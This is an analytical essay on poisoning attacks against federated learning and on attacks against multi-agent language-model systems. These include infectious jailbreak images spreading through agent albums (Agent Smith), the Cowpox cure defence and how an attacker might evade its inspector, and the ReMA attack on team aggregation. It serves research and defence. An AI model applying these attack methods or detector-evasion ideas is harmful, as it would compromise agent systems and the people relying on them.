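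Such a client still has to estimate how far its update can deviate before the server treats it as an outlier. It bases the estimate on how much the global model changes between rounds, assuming that these changes reflect the spread of the updates the server accepts. It then distorts its honest update by about that much. The server cannot withhold this information because the clients need each new model to train. The attackers also act alike without communicating, since they all run the same malicious code.

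Mouri and colleagues assume by default that 20 per cent of clients are hostile. On MNIST, where a neural network reached about 95 per cent accuracy without an attack, the XFED attack lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points under the median, 12.5 under a version of Krum that averages several selected updates, and 15 under the trimmed mean. Several newer defences did far worse. Under SignGuard, which looks for odd patterns of plus and minus signs in the updates, accuracy fell by 81 points. In a simulated cross-device system of 50,000 clients, of which the server sampled 500 per round, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 21 points.

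XFED often did more damage than attacks that assume more access. Against one clustering defence on MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 80 points, while Min-Max, an attack whose clients share their updates, lowered it by 24. Extra knowledge cannot weaken the best available attack, so Min-Max must fall far short of the best attack possible with the access it assumes. Comparing two published attacks is therefore a poor way to judge how much their access helps an attacker.

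FLTrust was the only defence that stayed effective throughout. Its server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and favours client updates that point in the same direction as the server's update. Mouri and colleagues object that this breaks the basic principle that the server in federated learning keeps no client data, but they still recommend FLTrust where somebody can collect such a dataset. The dataset has to be representative. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent when they skewed the server's dataset heavily towards some classes.

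XFED greatly reduces how much an attacker has to observe and communicate, but it does less to reduce the number of devices the attacker must control. With 5 per cent of clients hostile, it already broke five of the newer defences on MNIST, and the tests did not go below 1 per cent.

### How many phones an attacker can hold

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) criticises the whole line of research on poisoning attacks for assuming that attackers control an unrealistic number of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so the 25 per cent of clients that leading attacks assumed would mean 250 million Android devices. Even one per cent would mean 10 million.

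They combine what the attacker can change, what it can see and how often it can act into eight possible threat models, and judge two realistic. In one, the attacker alters the data on its clients once, before training begins, and never sees the model. In the other, it breaks into the devices, writes the updates itself, sees the model whenever the server selects one of its clients, and adapts its attack in every round. They reject the other six as inconsistent or pointless. For example, an attacker with enough access to a phone to read the model would not limit itself to altering the data.

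The paper limits an attacker who only alters data to 0.1 per cent of clients, and one who writes updates to 0.01 per cent. The earlier papers it surveyed used 20 to 50 per cent. On Gboard's scale, the new limits still allow a million phones in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The limits come from surveys of the field and discussion among experts at a Google workshop in 2020, not from measurements. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google Research, so they had a close view of such systems and perhaps an interest in their reputation.

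The argument for the limits is mostly about money. An attacker could buy phones and break their protections, but at about $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker could also rent an existing network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app or software component. The attacker then has to evade malware scanners and may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that people with such skills and so many hijacked phones could make money from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware instead. This assumes that the attacker wants money, but they suggest elsewhere that a provider might sabotage a competitor's model.

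They also consider an insider at the company that makes the app. An insider might well reach a tenth or more of the clients, but would then probably control the server too, which this research's threat model excludes. This is a good point about insiders in general, because access to many members often brings access to the centre as well. It does not rule out every route to a large share of clients, though. The popular software component on their own list could be inside an app on millions of phones, and its makers would have no access to the app company's server.

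### A ten-point fall

Shejwalkar and colleagues then attacked simulated cross-device systems within these limits. These are the accuracies they give for plain averaging, which has no defence at all:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
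| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is "highly robust". Its figures support this for data poisoning but not for model poisoning. On FEMNIST, a model-poisoning attacker with one client in ten thousand raises the error rate from 16.6 to 26.6 per cent, so the model makes 60 per cent more mistakes. The paper elsewhere calls a smaller fall in accuracy, from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82, "significant" for a working service. The size of the FEMNIST loss is uncertain, though, because a later passage gives it as about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning.

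Plain averaging works at all because the server rarely picks a compromised client. The FEMNIST simulation has 34,000 clients, of which about three are hostile, and the server samples 50 per round. The chance that a given round includes a hostile client is about 0.4 per cent, so a run of 500 rounds should have about two such rounds. But according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a single such round is enough to stop the model from learning anything further. They report accuracy at the best round of the run, so a model that collapses in round 300 still gets the best accuracy it reached before then. A provider that keeps old versions could go back to the best version, but could not safely train it further without a defence.

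This protection also shrinks as the sample grows, and production systems may sample up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01 per cent of clients were hostile, about 39 per cent of rounds that size would include at least one, compared with 0.5 per cent of rounds that sample 50. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that larger samples strengthen model poisoning against plain averaging, but their main claim omits this caveat. The other two tasks are harder to interpret because 0.01 per cent of the 1,000 simulated clients in CIFAR10 is a tenth of a client, and the same share in Purchase is half a client.

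Their evidence for simple defences is much better. Norm-bounding scales down any update whose size exceeds a fixed limit and then averages as usual. In the five-client example, a limit of 2 would turn −100 into −2, and the average would be 0.52 instead of −19.08. Attacks within the two limits lowered accuracy by at most one point on all three tasks under norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and the averaging version of Krum. When 0.1 per cent of clients wrote poisoned updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points under norm-bounding and not at all under the other two. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and, for norm-bounding, the exact limit, so the attacks were defence-aware. Capping how much data each client may contribute also made data poisoning nearly harmless.

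Cross-silo systems have far fewer members, so a single compromised member, such as a bank, could be a large share of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues still dismiss model poisoning there because the members are bound by contract and employ professionals to maintain their software, and because the attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout the training. For these systems, they tested only data poisoning by the banks' customers, which had no effect even under plain averaging.

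### Fake clients and real ones

All of this assumes that the service can keep fake accounts out. If it cannot, an attacker does not need to break into anyone's phone. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares compromised clients, which are real devices with real data, with fake clients, which are programs posing as devices. An attacker can run many fake clients on one computer and controls them completely. But fake clients have no data, so they do not show the attacker what an honest update looks like.

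Mozaffari and colleagues accept that services such as Gboard and Siri can exclude fakes on a large scale. They think fakes are plausible where an application relies on third-party code with weaker checks, or where a social network trains a model on its accounts, many of which are already bots.

For the costs, they suppose that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in a hundred has the target application. A fake client can run on any of them and costs $1, while a compromised one costs $100, because the attacker must rent a hundred devices to find it. They also propose a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and supplies its fake clients with the synthetic pictures. These are the results for CIFAR10, spread over 1,000 clients and aggregated with the median:

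| Hostile share | Hostile clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 fake | $112 | 49.0% |
| 10% | 100 compromised | $10,000 | 33.1% |
| 20% | 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 20% | 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 20% | 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 20% | 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

CIFAR10 has ten classes, so random guessing would score 10 per cent. At a hostile share of 20 per cent, a single compromised client gave the attacker most of the benefit that 200 would have. That client held one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. It added almost nothing to the number of hostile clients, so its value lay in its data, which the attacker could use to learn roughly what honest updates look like. The effect was weaker against norm-bounding, where accuracy at a hostile share of 10 per cent was 52.5 per cent with fakes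 alone, 49.5 with one real client among them and 41.7 when all the hostile clients were real.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The hundredfold difference in price comes entirely from the guess that one device in a hundred has the application. If every device had it, real clients would cost the same as fakes. The totals are also for a system of only 1,000 clients. Ten per cent of a service with a billion users would be at least 100 million devices, or $100 million at $1 each.

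### Another attempt at realism

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (March 2026) repeated the exercise and also found that research exaggerates the danger. The attacker they treat as realistic controls 1 to 10 per cent of clients, 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. In their setup, the server picks clients at random and uses plain averaging, and the clients differ in their data, computing power and connections.

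To show how demanding earlier assumptions were, Chen and colleagues imagine 100 clients, of which the server picks ten per round. They calculate that an attacker who wants a 99 per cent chance of at least four places must compromise 71 clients. That figure is right if the server can pick the same client twice in one round, but if it picks ten different clients, as it normally would, the answer is 69. An attacker also needs much less than a 99 per cent chance in each round. With 20 compromised clients, the attacker would get four or more places in about 11 per cent of rounds, and training lasts for hundreds of rounds.

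A second calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001 per cent and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients only needs the server to pick at least one of them each round, which has about a 13 per cent chance of happening.

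Chen and colleagues measured backdoor attacks, which teach a model to give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. Several attacks worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but results under realistic conditions varied widely between tasks and from round to round. On one set of tabular data, an attack that uses rare, untypical examples kept working while three others mostly failed. On another, an attack succeeded at one particular share of hostile clients, but at that share the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still succeeded on photographs and text. The study omits results for untargeted attacks, so it bears only indirectly on the argument between Fang and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues.

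Their survey of 14 platforms for building or simulating federated learning lists only three with any rule designed to resist poisoning. Most services built on the other 11 would presumably use plain averaging, the rule for which the claim of high robustness is weakest.

### The case for assuming more

Fang and colleagues found that their attacks took effect once more than 10 to 15 per cent of clients were hostile. They anticipated the argument about cost, replying that an attacker could reach such a share with fake devices. That reply works for the poorly protected services that Mozaffari and colleagues describe, but not for a service that can verify its devices.

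Mouri and colleagues respond to Shejwalkar and colleagues on well-protected systems by describing malware that reaches Android phones through a malicious app or a tampered software update, detects that a phone is taking part in federated learning and quietly alters its updates. Each copy works alone, so the attacker has no command server for investigators to find and no network to maintain. This removes part of the expense that Shejwalkar and colleagues counted, but the attacker must still infect the phones. As precedents, Mouri and colleagues cite the Android malware families Triada and Joker, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These show that malware can spread unnoticed and be aimed at chosen targets, but not that it could reach a fifth of the users of one app.

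Mouri and colleagues also explicitly disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues about plain averaging. Their experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because the smallest hostile share they tested is 100 times the disputed limit. The ten-point fall on FEMNIST that Shejwalkar and colleagues reported is better evidence for Mouri and colleagues' view.

The general argument for generous threat models also applies here, whatever phones cost, because a defence that withstands 20 per cent hostile clients also withstands 0.01 per cent. The strength of this argument depends on how much accuracy is lost and computation added by the stronger defence when nobody attacks. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR10 with unevenly distributed data, Krum reached 46.9 per cent accuracy without any attack, against 86.6 per cent for plain averaging. The version of Krum that averages several updates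 reached 86.2 per cent, but it compares every pair of updates, which for 5,000 clients means about 12.5 million comparisons per round. The trimmed mean reduces accuracy less than Krum. In a test by Fang and colleagues, it raised the error of a digit classifier from 4 to 6 per cent. Norm-bounding did not reduce accuracy and added hardly any computation, but attacks by Shejwalkar and colleagues got past it when 10 per cent of clients were hostile.

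The two sides therefore disagree more about whether any attacker controls a tenth of the clients than about what such an attacker could do. Neither has evidence from a real service. The low limits come from expert opinion and cost estimates. The 20 per cent figure is roughly the share at which earlier attacks began to work well.

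## Cowpox: an attacker who obtains the cure

Attackers in federated learning usually need to control many clients, but a single compromised agent may be enough where agents pass material to one another. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Agent Smith* with one altered image.

The simulated agents run on models that read both images and text. Each agent plays a character with a name and a personality, and has a history of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. When either memory is full, the oldest item is dropped. In every round, the simulation pairs the agents at random, with one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner writes a short plan based on its history, picks the image from its album that best fits the plan, and sends it with a question. After the answerer replies, both agents store the text, but only the answerer stores the image.

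The search uses CLIP, an encoder that turns words and pictures into lists of numbers so that a program can score how well they match. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and alters it slightly, either all over or in a thin border, until it outscores the other images in an album for any plan, so a questioner that has it will send it. The changes also make it a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, so both agents in the conversation produce a harmful sentence of the attacker's choosing. The answerer now has the image too and will send it on when its turn comes to ask a question, so the attacker only has to place the image in one album.

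### When the infection persists

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation of the kind used for diseases. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. Let β be the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for instance because it drops out of the album. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. The probability that a pair consists of a carrier asking and a clean agent answering is c(1 − c), which is divided by 2 because there is one pair for every two agents. The second term counts recoveries. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents carried the image at the start. Otherwise the infection dies out.

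Suppose β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The infected share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent. At that level, 7.5 per cent of agents catch the image in each round and 7.5 per cent lose it. To end the infection, a defender would have to raise γ to 0.4, cut β to 0.2, or do some of each.

A larger population delays the attacker very little. With the same two rates and one initial carrier, the equation gives about 18 rounds to infect half of 128 agents and about 47 to infect half of a million. In a simulation of 256 agents, Gu and colleagues found that 88 to 94 per cent had produced the harmful sentence by round 16 and over 99 per cent by round 24. Nearly all of the million agents in the paper's title succumbed within 32 rounds, but that run began with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. According to the equation, starting from one album would have added at least 14 rounds.

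The threshold assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) traces the threshold to Kephart and White's model of computer viruses, and notes that it falls towards zero in networks where a few members have very many contacts. Assuming random pairing may therefore make the defence look stronger than it is. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar equation to newer agents that infect one another through their messages. With five contacts per agent, it projects that 95 to 97 per cent of agents will be infected at any given time if operators clean up 5 per cent of infections per cycle, and roughly 36 to 58 per cent if they clean up half.

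### A cure that spreads like the virus

Gu and colleagues left open how a defender might get below the threshold. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for a defender who controls only a few agents. They argue that this is the practical case, because a system may consist of millions of agents on phones and vehicles, some of which the defender cannot modify. The defence therefore has to spread through agents that have not been modified to support it.

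Each of the defender's agents has an inspector, a language model that reads the agent's answers and judges whether they are harmful. The inspector's instructions come from a template that the agent picks at random from a pool. If the inspector flags an answer, the agent takes the image that caused it, which Wu and colleagues call the virus, and makes a "cure". It starts from either the virus or an ordinary picture it has stored, and alters it step by step until it scores slightly higher than the virus in a memory search that follows a harmful conversation. The agent then replaces the virus in its album with the cure, which spreads through normal conversation. An agent that receives the cure may still have the virus, but its search now ranks the cure higher, so it sends the cure.

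Wu and colleagues trace infection and cure through one agent, Mary. In round 3 she chats with Ronnie, the first infected agent, and the virus enters her album. In round 4 she is a questioner and sends the virus on. She remains infected until round 25, when Leanna sends her the cure, and in round 26 she passes the cure on.

The Cowpox paper also proves a condition for full recovery. Let ε be the chance that a cured questioner converts an infected answerer, and η the chance that an infected questioner converts a cured one. If ε is greater than η, the cured share rises to 100 per cent. The proof assumes a very large population in which agents never forget an image. By the same equations, the infected share rises to 100 per cent if η is greater than ε, so the defence depends on the cure scoring higher than the attacker's image.

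### Four defenders among 128 agents

The *Cowpox* results for cures that start from an ordinary picture come from experiments with 128 agents, four of them run by the defender. All 128 agents queried the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and used the same CLIP encoder. An agent counts as infected in a round if it produces the harmful output.

| Alteration allowed to the attacker | Peak share infected, without → with Cowpox | Infected at round 50 | Infected at least once by round 32 |
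|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | 99% → 73% | 94% → 3% | 100% → 90% |
| Border 8 pixels wide | 99% → 78% | 99% → 0% | 100% → 92% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 of 255 steps | 99% → 55% | 97% → 1% | 94% → 84% |
| Every pixel, by up to 16 of 255 steps | 100% → 71% | 94% → 3% | 100% → 91% |

Cures made from the virus itself gave similar figures. In either version, Cowpox cures infections much more than it prevents them. It clears almost every infection by round 50, but by then most agents have misbehaved at least once. If the harmful output were a payment or a deleted file, recovery would not undo it.

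The delay comes from having only four defenders. In any round, an infected agent has about a one in 64 chance of passing its image to one of them, and no cure exists until that happens. With 16 defenders, the peak fell to nearly 40 per cent.

### The attacker takes the cure

The defender's cure works only by reaching nearly every agent, including any that the attacker controls, so the defender cannot withhold it from the attacker. Wu and colleagues recognised this and tested an attacker who knows their strategy and has full access to some of the agents. This attacker lets the first outbreak run its course and copies the cure. It then optimises the cure picture further, so that it scores even higher in the memory search and again causes harmful output. At round 65 of 128, the attacker releases the result as a new virus.

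A second outbreak followed. Wu and colleagues describe its peak as much lower than that of the first, but give no figure. They conclude that some agents were also immune to the new virus, and attribute this to the cure's high score, which the attacker struggles to exceed while keeping the image harmful.

This is a more demanding test than many defences get, but its result is hard to interpret. If the new virus had outscored the cure, the equations from Wu and colleagues would predict that it would displace the cure, at least until the defender made another. A low peak suggests that the optimisation only partly succeeded, or that the defender's agents caught the new virus early. Wu and colleagues do not report the new virus's search score or how long the attacker worked on it. A single attempt with one method gives only a lower bound on the damage such an attacker could do.

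The test also doesn't show how much the cure helps the attacker, because it includes no comparison with an attacker who releases a fresh virus at round 65 without having seen the cure. If that outbreak were just as large, having the cure would have given the attacker no advantage.

The attacker's access differs between the threat model and the test. In the threat model, the attacker has white-box access to one agent, which Wu and colleagues call Patient Zero, and no access to any other. In the test, it has full access to "some of the agents", but Wu and colleagues don't say how many. One agent would be enough to obtain the cure, because each agent answers in about half the rounds and will soon receive a copy once the cure is common. Extra agents also add little to the spread. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of initially infected agents from 1 to 16, the outbreak came sooner but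 its peak hardly changed. Controlling several agents would be more useful for watching the defence, for instance to see where cures first appear.

### One model behind every agent

All 128 agents share one model and one encoder, so white-box access to one agent gives the attacker the parameters of all of them. (The same would be true in the invoice system if all ten agents ran the same model.) The attacker can then practise the attack on a private copy of the system, though without the honest agents' albums and chat histories.

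The attack in *Agent Smith* needed little of this missing information. Gu and colleagues optimised their image on 512 chat records from a separate, uninfected system of 64 agents, and it worked on a new system whose characters did not appear in those records. Images made from fewer records generally spread more slowly but could still infect a large share of the agents.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the inspector used the same LLaVA model as the agents, so an attacker who controls one agent also has the detector's weights. The pool of templates is the closest thing Cowpox has to a secret key, but it is a weak one because an attacker could write similar templates and use them as a surrogate.

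Wu and colleagues chose a single model partly to save computing, and they acknowledge that this makes the system easier to infect. Research on whether attacks transfer between models gives mixed evidence on how much using different models would help. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that image jailbreaks worked reliably on the models they were made for, but transferred only partly, and only to "highly similar" models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), altered images misled a CLIP-based system 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept the language model but replaced CLIP with encoders trained to resist such images, the success rate fell to 0.6 per cent or less. Attacks made on one of these hardened encoders transferred better to the others, so a defender who replaced CLIP with several of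 them would gain less variety than the number of encoders suggests.

Results for self-driving car models were much less reassuring. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested printed-style patches, which are more conspicuous than Gu and colleagues' slight alterations. Patches made for one model still succeeded 58 to 72 per cent of the time on models with other architectures.

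An attacker who knows which models are in use can also prepare for all of them. Gu and colleagues optimised one image against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP and infected almost every agent in a population split evenly between the two. Wu and colleagues assigned two models and two encoders at random and found that the virus did worse, while Cowpox worked almost as well as before. Both models are free to download, so an attacker who knows their names can get white-box access without a compromised agent, and needs one only to insert the virus and collect the cure.

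### Whether a cure is easier to find than a virus

Wu and colleagues also argue that the defender will always have the easier task. The attacker needs an image that scores highly in the memory search and causes harmful output, whereas the defender needs only the high score. Let S be the set of images that someone can make by altering a picture, H the harmful images in S, and R(x) the search score of image x. The argument is that

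the maximum of R(x) over S ≥ the maximum of R(x) over H

because H is part of S. They conclude that for any virus, some cure scores at least as high.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the highest-scoring image in S may itself be harmful. Under the argument as written, the virus would qualify as its own cure, since it scores at least as high as itself. A usable cure has to come from the harmless part of S, and the argument does not compare that part with H. If the best harmful image scored 0.34 and the best harmless one 0.33, no cure could outscore the virus. The experiments did find cures, and one probably exists in most cases because harmless images are presumably far more common than harmful ones, but a capable attacker would look for the cases where none exists.

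Keeping the cure harmless is also a practical problem. When Wu and colleagues start from the virus, they usually raise its search score without trying to remove the harmful effect, which they found disappears by itself in most cases. They checked 200 viruses by comparing the agents' answers before infection and after the cure. The average textual similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.82 and 0.87, against about 0.01 for answers to the virus. A few cures could have remained harmful without lowering these averages much. Such a cure would be worse than the virus, because it would rank higher in every album search and the defender's own agents would spread it.

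The inequality also requires both sides to choose from the same set S, so they must have the same limit on how far they may alter a picture. Gu and colleagues limited the attacker so that people would not notice the alteration. If nobody looks at the albums, an attacker could ignore that limit, but a defender who wants the cure to remain a normal picture would still have to respect it. The sets also differ if the two sides start from different pictures, as they do when the defender builds its cure from an ordinary image.

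Even if a suitable cure exists, the defender's agent has to find it step by step while the virus is spreading. CLIP's match score has a fixed maximum, so a virus close to that maximum leaves little room for a cure to score higher. The ranking can also change with the search text, so a cure optimised for searches after harmful conversations may rank below the virus in other searches.

The defence doesn't begin until the inspector detects the virus, and the inspector is mediocre. With a single check, it classified 84.7 per cent of test outputs correctly. Another 12.5 per cent were harmful outputs that it passed, and 2.8 per cent were harmless outputs that it flagged. Wu and colleagues label the last two figures as false negative and false positive rates, but the three add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the whole test set. If half the outputs were harmful, the inspector missed a quarter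 of those. With three checks, any of which could raise the alarm, missed harmful outputs fell to 3.0 per cent of the test set and false alarms rose to 7.9 per cent.

Wu and colleagues reply that the defender's agents encounter the virus repeatedly, so a miss only causes a delay. This holds if misses are random, but fails against an output that the inspector consistently takes for harmless. A simulation in *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of poisoned memories in agents, shows how much the detector can matter. Five poisoned entries began to spread among 20 agents. At a loose detection threshold, four of the five got through and the poison reached 90 per cent of agents in 14 steps, the same as with no defence. A stricter threshold stopped it completely.

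The claim that "for any virus there is a cure" assumes that the defender moves last. If the attacker can respond to the cure with a better virus, the defender needs another cure, and each new virus spreads freely until it reaches one of the four defenders and the inspector flags it. The test at round 65 allowed the attacker one such response, but an attacker could prepare several images and release another whenever infections fell. Wu and colleagues ran ten different viruses together, but introduced them all at the start.

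The defence-aware attacker in the tests targeted only the search score. The tests did not try other attacks available to someone who knew the design. Such an attacker could target the inspector, by choosing harmful outputs that it tends to accept or by making the image appear harmless when examined. With only four defenders, it might be worth identifying them to avoid or hijack them. An attacker could also provoke false alarms, so that the defender's agents flooded the albums with needless cures.

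The simulations also don't model everything an attacker could do with an agent it controls. The attacker puts an image into an agent's album, and the agent then follows the normal rules, so it can be cured like any other. A fully compromised agent could refuse the cure and send the virus in every conversation it started.

### A rival that spreads no cure

Ma, Yang and Zhang objected in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (May 2026) that Cowpox replaces one dominant image with another. Cured agents keep retrieving the cure, so their conversations grow alike, and Ma and colleagues think this suppresses the symptoms without real recovery. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that agents tend to settle on one or two cures, which may make their conversations monotonous.

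Ma and colleagues measured the variety of the images that agents retrieved over 64 rounds, compared with an unattacked system. Under one attack on LLaVA agents, variety was 27 per cent of normal without a defence, 42 per cent with Cowpox and 100 per cent with their own method, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP). FLP did less well on another model, InternVL2, where it retained 54 per cent of normal variety, though Cowpox retained only 18 per cent.

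FLP has each agent check itself before it talks to anyone by holding imaginary conversations under several personalities, four by default. A healthy agent should pick different images and give different answers as its personality changes, while an infected one keeps returning to the virus. If both the images and the answers are too uniform, the agent concludes it is infected. It then deletes its newest image if its behaviour has just changed. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the album and tests the halves until it has narrowed down where the virus is. In a separate test, this removed 97.7 per cent of viruses but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless images.

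These are the infection figures that Ma and colleagues report for a population of 128 agents, when the attacker may alter every pixel by up to 16 steps:

| Model | Peak infected, no defence | Peak infected, Cowpox | Infected at round 24, Cowpox | Ever infected, Cowpox | Ever infected, FLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 41% | 7% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL2 | 92% | 74% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
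| Qwen2-VL | 91% | 83% | 67% | 100% | 0% |

On LLaVA, Cowpox's peak is lower here than in Wu and colleagues' test with the same limit, where it was about 70 per cent. Cowpox's figures for the other two models are poor, but round 24 is early to judge it, because in Wu and colleagues' tests more than half the agents were still infected at round 32 and almost none at round 50. Ma and colleagues also tested InstructBLIP, but the figures for Cowpox and for no defence match those for InternVL2 to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error.

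Cowpox requires the defender to have full control of a few agents, including their models, but needs nothing from the rest. FLP does not need access to the internals of the models or the search system, but it needs every agent's chat history and album, and every agent has to carry out the checks. Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox for systems where no defender has that kind of access to every agent, so FLP is not a substitute there, even though its figures are better.

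FLP's zeros also depend on the attacker's agents defending themselves. Ma and colleagues explain that in most settings FLP cleared every virus before the first conversation. At that point the virus was only in the four albums where the attacker had put it, so those four agents must have run the check and deleted it. An attacker with real control of an agent would switch the check off. Over 64 rounds, four such agents would start about 128 conversations and send the virus in each. The honest agents might prevent an epidemic by cleaning their albums before talking to anyone else, but many could still give a harmful answer when they first receive the image.

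Ma and colleagues did not test FLP against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attacker faces a conflict, because a virus spreads by making agents behave uniformly and FLP detects uniform behaviour. This conflict is real for the images, since agents have to keep choosing the virus image for it to spread. It is weaker for the answers, which can be harmful in many ways. FLP raises the alarm only if images and answers are both too uniform, so a virus that produced sufficiently varied answers would go undetected. Ma and colleagues also assert that an attacker could get past Cowpox simply by training a virus that the memory search is more likely to retrieve, but they did not run that attack, and Wu and colleagues' one attempt at it produced only a smaller outbreak.

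## Malicious members in teams of language-model agents

In many teams of language-model agents, a hostile agent can get its own answer into the final result without infecting other agents. A manager agent splits a task into subtasks, gives each subtask to a group of agents with the same role, and uses an aggregation rule to turn the group's written answers into one. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) present ReMA, an attack on such teams, and SecMAS, an aggregation rule meant to withstand it. They also add and remove individual pieces of the attacker's knowledge, so readers can work out how much each piece helps the attacker.

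### What the attacker knows and what it has to guess

The attacker dictates the answers of the agents it controls and can coordinate them. It has white-box access to their models, standing instructions and subtasks. Wang and colleagues describe three ways to gain this control: the team may include agents from untrusted suppliers, its agents may belong to several parties, one of them hostile, or the attacker may break into a computer that runs an agent. The first two routes don't limit the attacker to a minority, since one supplier could provide six of a team's ten agents.

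Three further pieces of knowledge vary. Where one is missing, the attacker uses a surrogate:

| Knowledge | How an attacker might get it | Surrogate if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents' answers | Break into the channel between agents and manager | Eight answers from agents the attacker runs itself |
| Aggregation rule | Read what the developer publishes to win trust | Rules drawn from a list of six, changed every three rounds |
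| Manager's model | Read a published configuration | Three models drawn from a list of six |

Wang and colleagues concede that the attacker's access to the honest agents' answers may not apply widely in practice. They include it to estimate an upper bound on the threat, as do Fang and colleagues, with whom they share an author.

ReMA searches for effective lies by trial and error. When a subtask reaches a hostile agent's group, one language model writes candidate sets of answers for the hostile agents. A surrogate manager combines each set with the honest answers or their stand-ins. Another model then scores the outcome from the attacker's point of view and explains what worked. In the next round, the first model writes four new versions of each of the two best sets. Over 15 rounds, this gives the attacker 116 attempts per subtask. The attacker can start only after the subtask arrives and,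 if it uses the real honest answers, after the honest agents have finished. A manager that enforced a short deadline would make this harder.

Even the least informed attacker in these experiments knows a lot. Its list of six possible aggregation rules includes the real one, and it tries up to five of them in 15 rounds, so it has probably practised against the right rule. Its list of possible manager models also includes the real one. Its stand-ins for the honest agents' answers come from the same models and software frameworks that those agents use. An outsider without this information would presumably do worse.

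### What each piece of knowledge is worth

The experiments covered education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with 100 tasks in each. Every team had four groups of ten agents. For each task, two of the forty agents were hostile, both in the same group. An untargeted attack succeeded if the team's final answer was wrong in any substantial way, and a targeted attack succeeded only if the final answer matched a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged whether each attack had succeeded.

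The attack success rate reached 100 per cent when the attacker had all three pieces of knowledge. When the attacker had none of them, untargeted attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time and targeted attacks 49 per cent, on news tasks with a manager that simply summarised its agents' answers.

The results for legal tasks under DecentLLMs, Jo and Park's system in which several evaluator models score each answer, show all eight combinations.

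| Honest answers known | Rule known | Manager's model known | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 54% | 46% |
| No | No | Yes | 53% | 48% |
| Yes | No | No | 50% | 53% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 55% | 51% |
| No | Yes | No | 79% | 57% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 78% | 67% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92% | 84% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 94% | 81% |

Knowing the rule raises the success rate of untargeted attacks by 25 to 39 percentage points. Knowing the manager's model adds 13 to 16 points if the attacker also knows the rule, and almost nothing otherwise. Seeing the honest answers changes the success rate by at most four points, which is within the noise for 100 tasks. In targeted attacks, seeing the honest answers helps a little more, but knowing the rule still helps most.

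An attacker who has only read the developer's documentation does almost as well here as one who also reads every message, so the knowledge that is hardest to get helps the attacker least. Fang and colleagues found the reverse for the trimmed mean. A likely reason is that the evaluators in DecentLLMs score each answer by itself, so a persuasive lie wins no matter exactly what the other agents wrote.

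DeSummary, another rule in the comparison, discards answers that look like injected instructions and summarises the rest. The honest answers matter more under this rule, as one would expect, because a summary mixes all the answers. For an attacker who didn't know the manager's model, the average success rate of untargeted attacks over the five subjects was 47 per cent if the attacker knew neither the honest answers nor the rule, 61 per cent if it knew only the honest answers, 68 per cent if it knew only the rule, and 82 per cent if it knew both.

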